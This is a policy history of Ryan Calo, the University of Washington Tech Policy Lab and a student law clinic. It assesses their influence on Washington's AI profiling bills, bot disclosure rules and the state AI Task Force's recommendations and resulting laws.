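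He also pointed to legislation in Washington that protects health information even when a company has inferred it from other data. This was apparently the My Health My Data Act, the subject of the clinic's pamphlet. The act addresses a problem he had raised in the primer, though its drafters may not have read his work.

Calo has become firmer about who should regulate AI. In UW News' *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026), he defended state AI laws against federal preemption, arguing that states should experiment and learn from one another. He had noted the value of such experiments in 2017, when he still doubted the case for general AI laws. With Citron, he extended the argument to cities. The clinic's students took the opposite position on self-driving cars in 2018, advising the state to stop cities from making their own rules.

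Calo still wants more expertise in government, the return of the Office of Technology Assessment, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. He did not discuss extinction in any of these three interviews, so they don't show whether he has changed his mind about it.

### Whose work the primer is

Calo is the primer's only author, and his curriculum vitae lists it as an invited article. In his author's note, he thanks Madeline Lamo for research assistance and discloses that he co-directs an "interdisciplinary lab" whose funders include Microsoft and two foundations. He doesn't name the lab or mention the clinic. The publication list in the Tech Policy Lab's ten-year report includes other articles that Calo wrote alone, but not the primer.

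The lab contributed indirectly to the primer. Lamo is on its list of former law students, and Calo cited earlier work by his Co-Director, Batya Friedman, and twice cited the lab's study of Seattle's open data. The primer is Calo's own essay, with no visible contribution from the clinic.

### The lab's AI work and its claims of influence

Calo had argued for government expertise three years earlier, in his 2014 paper "The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission". The Tech Policy Lab says the paper introduced the idea of a federal advisory committee for AI, and notes that a 2020 law led to such a committee, which began work in 2022. This description makes Calo's proposal sound closer to the result than it was. Congress created an advisory committee within an existing department, which Calo's primer listed as a separate option from a standalone robotics commission.

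In May 2016 the lab and the law school co-hosted the first of four White House public workshops on AI. Several of the speakers appear in Calo's primer, in which he thanks Oren Etzioni, quotes Pedro Domingos and cites an article he wrote with Kate Crawford. The workshop therefore contributed to Calo's thinking, or at least to his contacts, but its effect on federal policy is harder to identify.

"Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?" (2018) grew out of an experiment in which researchers from the lab and elsewhere put stickers on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as, for example, a speed limit sign. Calo, Kohno, David O'Hair and two colleagues then asked whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers such tricks, since the law is mainly about unauthorized access to computers and putting a sticker on a sign doesn't involve logging in to one. O'Hair also helped present the clinic's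 advice to the state on self-driving cars that October, including a recommendation to update data security laws. He is the closest link between the lab's AI research and that advice, but the recommendation is too general to trace to the paper.

In "Regulating Bot Speech" (2019), Lamo and Calo warned that laws requiring automated accounts to identify themselves could conflict with the First Amendment and stifle a new form of expression. In the Tech Policy Lab's *2018 Annual Report*, the directors stated that the lab's work had influenced California's bot disclosure bill. Later in the report, the lab wrote more cautiously that the work was "apparently resulting in changes" to the bill's language, after The New York Times covered it in July 2018.

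The evidence supports only the cautious version. The lab does not identify the words that changed or name a legislator who changed them because of the paper. The final law covers only bots that mislead people to sell something or influence a vote, and that narrow scope fits the paper's advice. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also objected to earlier versions on free speech grounds. Calo sits on its advisory board, which makes the lab's effect even harder to isolate.

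### What reached the courts and the city

The evidence of the lab's influence is stronger in Washington's courts. The lab's Diverse Voices method involves people from groups that policymakers tend to overlook in drafting technology policy. Organizers recruit "experiential experts", who know a problem from their own lives, to comment on a draft in short panels, and the draft's writers then revise it. The lab first tried the method on documents about augmented reality and automated vehicles, and published a guide to it in 2017.

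In spring 2018 the lab ran panels on Washington's Access to Justice Technology Principles, which guide how the state's courts buy and use technology. Formerly incarcerated people, immigrants, rural residents and legal professionals commented on a proposed revision. In August the lab reported that the drafters had responded by adding two principles, on keeping a human touch and on language access, and had sent the document to the state Supreme Court for adoption.

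This account also comes from the lab, but it identifies the panels, the document and the additions, so a reader can check it, unlike the California claim. Calo contributed little to the result. Lassana Magassa, Meg Young and Friedman wrote the guide, and Magassa and Friedman later wrote about the work done with the courts.

Calo helped write the lab's study of Seattle's open data, "Push, Pull, and Spill", with Jan Whittington and others. The title refers to three ways a city's data gets out. Officials push it onto public websites, people pull it out with records requests, and the city and its contractors spill it. The team made 25 recommendations for protecting privacy, and city managers had carried out all but one by August 2018, according to the lab.

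The clinic's students helped amend a related city law, Seattle's Surveillance Ordinance, which requires departments to get the City Council's approval before they acquire surveillance technology. The lab was concerned with data leaving the city's control rather than with how the city collects it, but the two subjects overlap because a records request can lead to the release of camera recordings.

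Even so, there is no sign that the lab and the clinic worked together on them. When the lab describes the study's impact, it doesn't mention the ordinance or the clinic, and it credits the follow-up work to the city and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Calo told UW News in 2026 that law students "can work in the clinic or the Tech Policy Lab", but he didn't describe any joint project.

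## Washington's AI bills and the state AI Task Force

In January 2020 a committee of the Washington House heard a bill that would have banned many automated judgments about people. Jevan Hutson, now the clinic's director, was then its lead student advocate on AI. In 2024 the state created an AI Task Force, and the clinic did research for it under Hutson's direction.

### A ban on AI-enabled profiling

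The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2644* (2020) defined AI-enabled profiling as an automated or semiautomated process that analyzes a person's "external or internal characteristics" to determine, infer or categorize their state of mind, character, propensities, employability, politics, religion, immigration status or membership in a legally protected class.

The bill would have banned profiling equipment in places open to the public, such as stores, restaurants, libraries, schools and hospitals. It would also have barred anyone from using profiling to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on Washington residents, such as refusing someone a loan, housing, insurance, a job or health care, or decisions in criminal justice. Both bans would have applied to companies and to state and local agencies. The Seattle technology news site GeekWire illustrated the bill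 with the example of a convenience store owner whose security cameras run predictive software.

Anyone harmed by a violation could have sued for at least $1,000 if it was negligent or $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless, plus legal fees and a court order to stop the violation. A violation would also have broken the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets the Attorney General sue on residents' behalf, according to the Washington State House of Representatives Office of Program Research's *Bill Analysis HB 2644* (2020).

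In his primer, Calo had asked officials to work out which consequential decisions are suitable for machines, but this bill barred machines from making a whole class of them. The bill's main weakness was that it was too broad. A credit score is arguably an inference about a person's "propensity" to repay, and the bill made no exception for consent, proven accuracy or human review. Read literally, it might have ended ordinary credit scoring in the state.

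Norma Smith, who had sponsored the 2016 statute on the privacy office, was the bill's lead sponsor. The House technology committee held a hearing on January 28. It then scheduled the bill for a possible vote at two meetings but took no action at either. Members had a proposed amendment to consider at the second meeting, on February 4. The ban never became law.

### Hutson's part in the bill

The text of House Bill 2644 and the staff analysis name the sponsors but no outside drafter. The case for Hutson's involvement therefore rests on timing and later writing. Hutson led the clinic's AI advocacy during the session in which the committee heard the bill. Two years later, in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, Stark and Hutson (2022) argued against software that revives physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face or body. They urged lawmakers to ban such software in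 places of public accommodation and to declare it unfair and deceptive in itself.

House Bill 2644 would have done both for AI-enabled profiling. The shared legal design is better evidence of a link than the shared subject, because a lawmaker worried about profiling could have chosen audits, licenses or a right to opt out instead. But the article came after the bill, so Hutson may have taken the design from the bill rather than contributed it. Hutson probably advocated for the bill as part of the clinic's work, judging by the job and the dates, but this doesn't show that the clinic drafted anything.

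### Senate Bill 5116

In 2021 Senator Bob Hasegawa reintroduced the profiling ban in Senate Bill 5116, which covered only government. According to GeekWire, the bill would have barred agencies from using AI-enabled profiling in public spaces and required them to publish a report on any automated decision system before using it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2021) testified in favor, noting that the bill also prohibited profiling with significant legal effects. Consumer Reports (2021) welcomed the ban and the requirement for public comment before an agency could use a system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington also supported the bill.

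Once narrowed to government, the bill no longer covered private lenders, landlords and shops. The new reports added a type of procedural safeguard that Stark and Hutson later considered inadequate for physiognomic AI. Hutson had finished law school by then, and there is no evidence tying the clinic to the Senate bill.

Senate Bill 5116 did not pass. In 2021 the state had an Automated Decision Systems Workgroup, whose members included the technologist Jon Pincus (Pincus, *Testimony opposing Washington HB 1951, weak algorithmic discrimination legislation*). Hasegawa tried again in 2023 with Senate Bill 5356, which proposed minimum standards of fairness and accountability for systems that agencies buy or use. A Senate committee did not act on the bill before the deadline, despite overwhelmingly favorable testimony, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision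 Systems in Washington state (UPDATED)*.

### What the students did for the Task Force

In 2024 the legislature created the 19-member AI Task Force at the request of Bob Ferguson, then Attorney General. Legislative leaders chose four members from their own chambers and Ferguson appointed the rest. The law required the Attorney General's Office to staff the group and the group to cover many topics, from training data to racial equity, in three reports.

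The office asked the clinic for background research. Eight students did it in 2024–25, led by Ilinca Slabu, who also belonged to the lab, and supervised by Hutson. They divided up hundreds of documents, according to UW Law:

- Zach Kogut built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, met a veto or stuck in committee.
- Carter Gale summarized federal, state and some local civil rights laws and how governments enforce them.
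- Esha Kher worked on how the United States could adopt other countries' approaches.
- Other students collected cases of harm, such as faulty facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests.

The team also researched court decisions and pending lawsuits about AI. It finished the first part in the fall, before the Task Force's first report came out that December, and continued through the academic year.

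The *Inaugural Report of the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, which the Attorney General's Office published in 2024, thanks the clinic's students and faculty for "invaluable research assistance in the preparation of this report". The thanks appear in the first footnote of an appendix on AI legislation in the United States and abroad, which suggests that the students' research was mainly for that appendix, although "this report" could mean the whole document.

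The appendix supports this reading. It sorts state bills much as Kogut's spreadsheet did, covering new laws, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and bills in four states that never left committee. It also covers the European Union and six other countries, but it only describes their rules, while Kher said the students had tried to recommend how to use them. The students' other work is harder to find in the report. The appendix has no section on lawsuits and no survey of civil rights law. The main text discusses biased facial recognition, but it relies on well-known research by Joy Buolamwini that the report's writers could have found without help.

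The students therefore probably supplied much of the material for one appendix, but staff may have rewritten all of it. Neither UW Law nor the Attorney General's Office says who wrote which passage.

Two details in the appendix bear on the clinic's links to its own past and to the lab. The paragraph on profiling describes laws in Indiana, Minnesota, Tennessee and Virginia that let consumers opt out, but omits Washington's own attempts at a ban, perhaps because the appendix concentrates on recent bills. The appendix also presents California's bot disclosure law as a 2024 enactment, though California passed it in 2018, after Lamo and Calo had written about the bill. Anyone at the lab who had worked on their paper would probably have caught the mistake, so it is modest evidence that the lab did not review the appendix. None of the appendix's 86 footnotes cites Calo or the lab.

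### The recommendation on fabricated images

In 2024, Washington extended its laws on child sexual abuse material to fabricated images, including those made with AI, but only if they depicted an "identifiable" minor. In its December report that year, the Task Force made a single recommendation, that the legislature drop this condition.

The appendix compares Washington's law with those of other states, some of which do not require an identifiable minor. This showed lawmakers that the proposed change had precedents. The students' research is relevant here because a spreadsheet of state laws would produce this kind of finding.

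But the Task Force did not rely on the students' work when it gave its reasons. It argued that the condition made the law harder to enforce, since police who find an image may not know whether it is real, and that fabricated images take up time needed to find real victims. It cited a national clearinghouse for missing children, a Stanford investigation and testimony on the 2024 law. There is no sign that the students' work prompted the recommendation, though it may have reassured members about it.

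### Eleven recommendations and four laws

The Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) added eight recommendations in December 2025. The task force adopted two more at its last public meeting, in April 2026, and released its final report on July 1. By then, lawmakers had introduced legislation on eight of the eleven recommendations and enacted four in whole or in part, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office (2026). Christine Brewer, a lobbyist for an insurance agents' association, matched the recommendations to their bills (Brewer (2026), in *Washington State AI Task Force Final Report*).

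| Recommendation | Adopted | Bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover fabricated abuse images even if the minor is not identifiable | 2024 | SB 5105 | Enacted |
| Stop insurers from denying care on the basis of AI alone | 2025 | SB 5395 | Enacted |
| Make police disclose their use of AI | 2025 | SB 6002 | Enacted for license plate readers only |
| Regulate companion chatbots | 2026 | HB 2225 | Enacted |
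| Require risk management for high-risk AI | 2025 | HB 2157, SB 6284 | Died |
| Make developers describe their training data | 2025 | HB 1168 | Died |
| Fund AI projects by small businesses | 2025 | HB 1833 | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| Develop guidelines for AI at work | 2025 | Amendment to HB 1833 | Rejected |
| Adopt federal principles for trustworthy AI | 2025 | None | – |
| Invest in science, technology and AI education | 2025 | None | – |
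| Create a permanent advisory body | 2026 | None | – |

The official count of four overstates the Task Force's influence, judging by the dates. The legislature passed the chatbot bill on March 11, 2026, according to Pinto and Nalaschi (2026) in *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action*. The Task Force voted to recommend such rules six weeks later, on April 24. The bill on insurers was already before the legislature in 2025, months before the Task Force endorsed the idea. The recommendation on fabricated images is the clearest case of one that led to a law. That bill followed the December 2024 report, passed the Senate in 2025 and became law in 2026.

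The bill on high-risk AI covered much the same decisions as House Bill 2644, including hiring, lending, housing and insurance. But it would have required developers and users of AI only to take "reasonable care" against discrimination, and a court could have ordered a company to change its conduct but not to pay damages. The bill died without a floor vote in either chamber. The Task Force had also asked legislators to consider whether some high-risk uses need "outright bans", which was the idea behind the 2020 bill.

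Yuki Ishizuka, who represented the Attorney General's Office on the Task Force, told GeekWire (2026) that broad governance or transparency bills are harder to link with harm to people. The clinic's students had collected examples of such harm for the same office. Industry opposition and compliance costs also counted against the broad bills, so more examples might not have been enough to pass them.

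It is unclear whether the clinic contributed after the first report. UW Law expected the students' research to continue through 2025. The Task Force later commissioned three studies, including an overview of state and federal law that would have suited Gale's civil rights research, but the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists them without naming who did the work. In the interim report, the Task Force's account of whom its subcommittees had consulted includes the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Transparency Coalition but not the clinic.

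Some of the clinic's earlier work reached the Task Force indirectly. Katy Ruckle, a Task Force member who helped lead two of its subcommittees, is the state's chief privacy officer. Alex Alben held that post when he worked with the clinic. The Task Force also cited Seattle's surveillance technology rules, which clinic students had helped amend, as an example of local standards for police.

### The lab, Calo and the Task Force

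The 2024 law reserved a seat for someone from a university or research institution with expertise in "the design and effect of an algorithmic system". Ferguson appointed Magdalena Balazinska, who chaired the subcommittees on education and health care. She held the seat as director of the university's computer science school, which is one of the lab's three home schools. She is not a Co-Director of the lab, though a Co-Director would also have fitted the law's description.

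None of the lab's Co-Directors appears on the Task Force's membership or subcommittee lists. Most subcommittee meetings were open to the public, so someone from the lab may have commented at one without being listed. The lab had a personal connection to the research through Slabu's team, but UW Law credits that work to the clinic alone.

Calo was not a member either. His only documented involvement came after the final report, when he spoke on a panel about the report at a Seattle startup incubator. He predicted many lawsuits under the new chatbot law, because violating it also violates the Consumer Protection Act, which lets consumers sue. House Bill 2644 would have been enforced the same way. Calo expected the Attorney General to pursue companies such as Meta before small startups.

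Calo also criticized the Task Force's omissions. He wanted the companies that profit from AI to pay for its costs, and he doubted that the recommendations dealt directly with redistribution. These criticisms extend his primer's questions about taxation and labor. They may affect a later session, but they came too late to shape the reports or the four laws.

### Emotion recognition, prisons and biometrics

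For 2024–25, the clinic also planned to study biometric privacy, alongside its records requests to police agencies and the Department of Corrections. UW Law says only that students "will" do these three projects and gives no findings, so it is unknown whether they changed any policy.

The biometric study was to cover recent enforcement and legislation on data such as fingerprints and face scans, in states including Washington, Texas and Illinois. All three teams were to write reports with recommendations for policymakers.

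The project on police use of emotion recognition is the closest to House Bill 2644. Using software to infer a suspect's emotions is an automated judgment about "state of mind", the first item in the bill's definition of profiling. The bill would have barred police from using such software to make significant decisions about people. The students instead tried to find out which agencies had it. Washington's 2026 disclosure law doesn't provide that information, because it covers only license plate readers.
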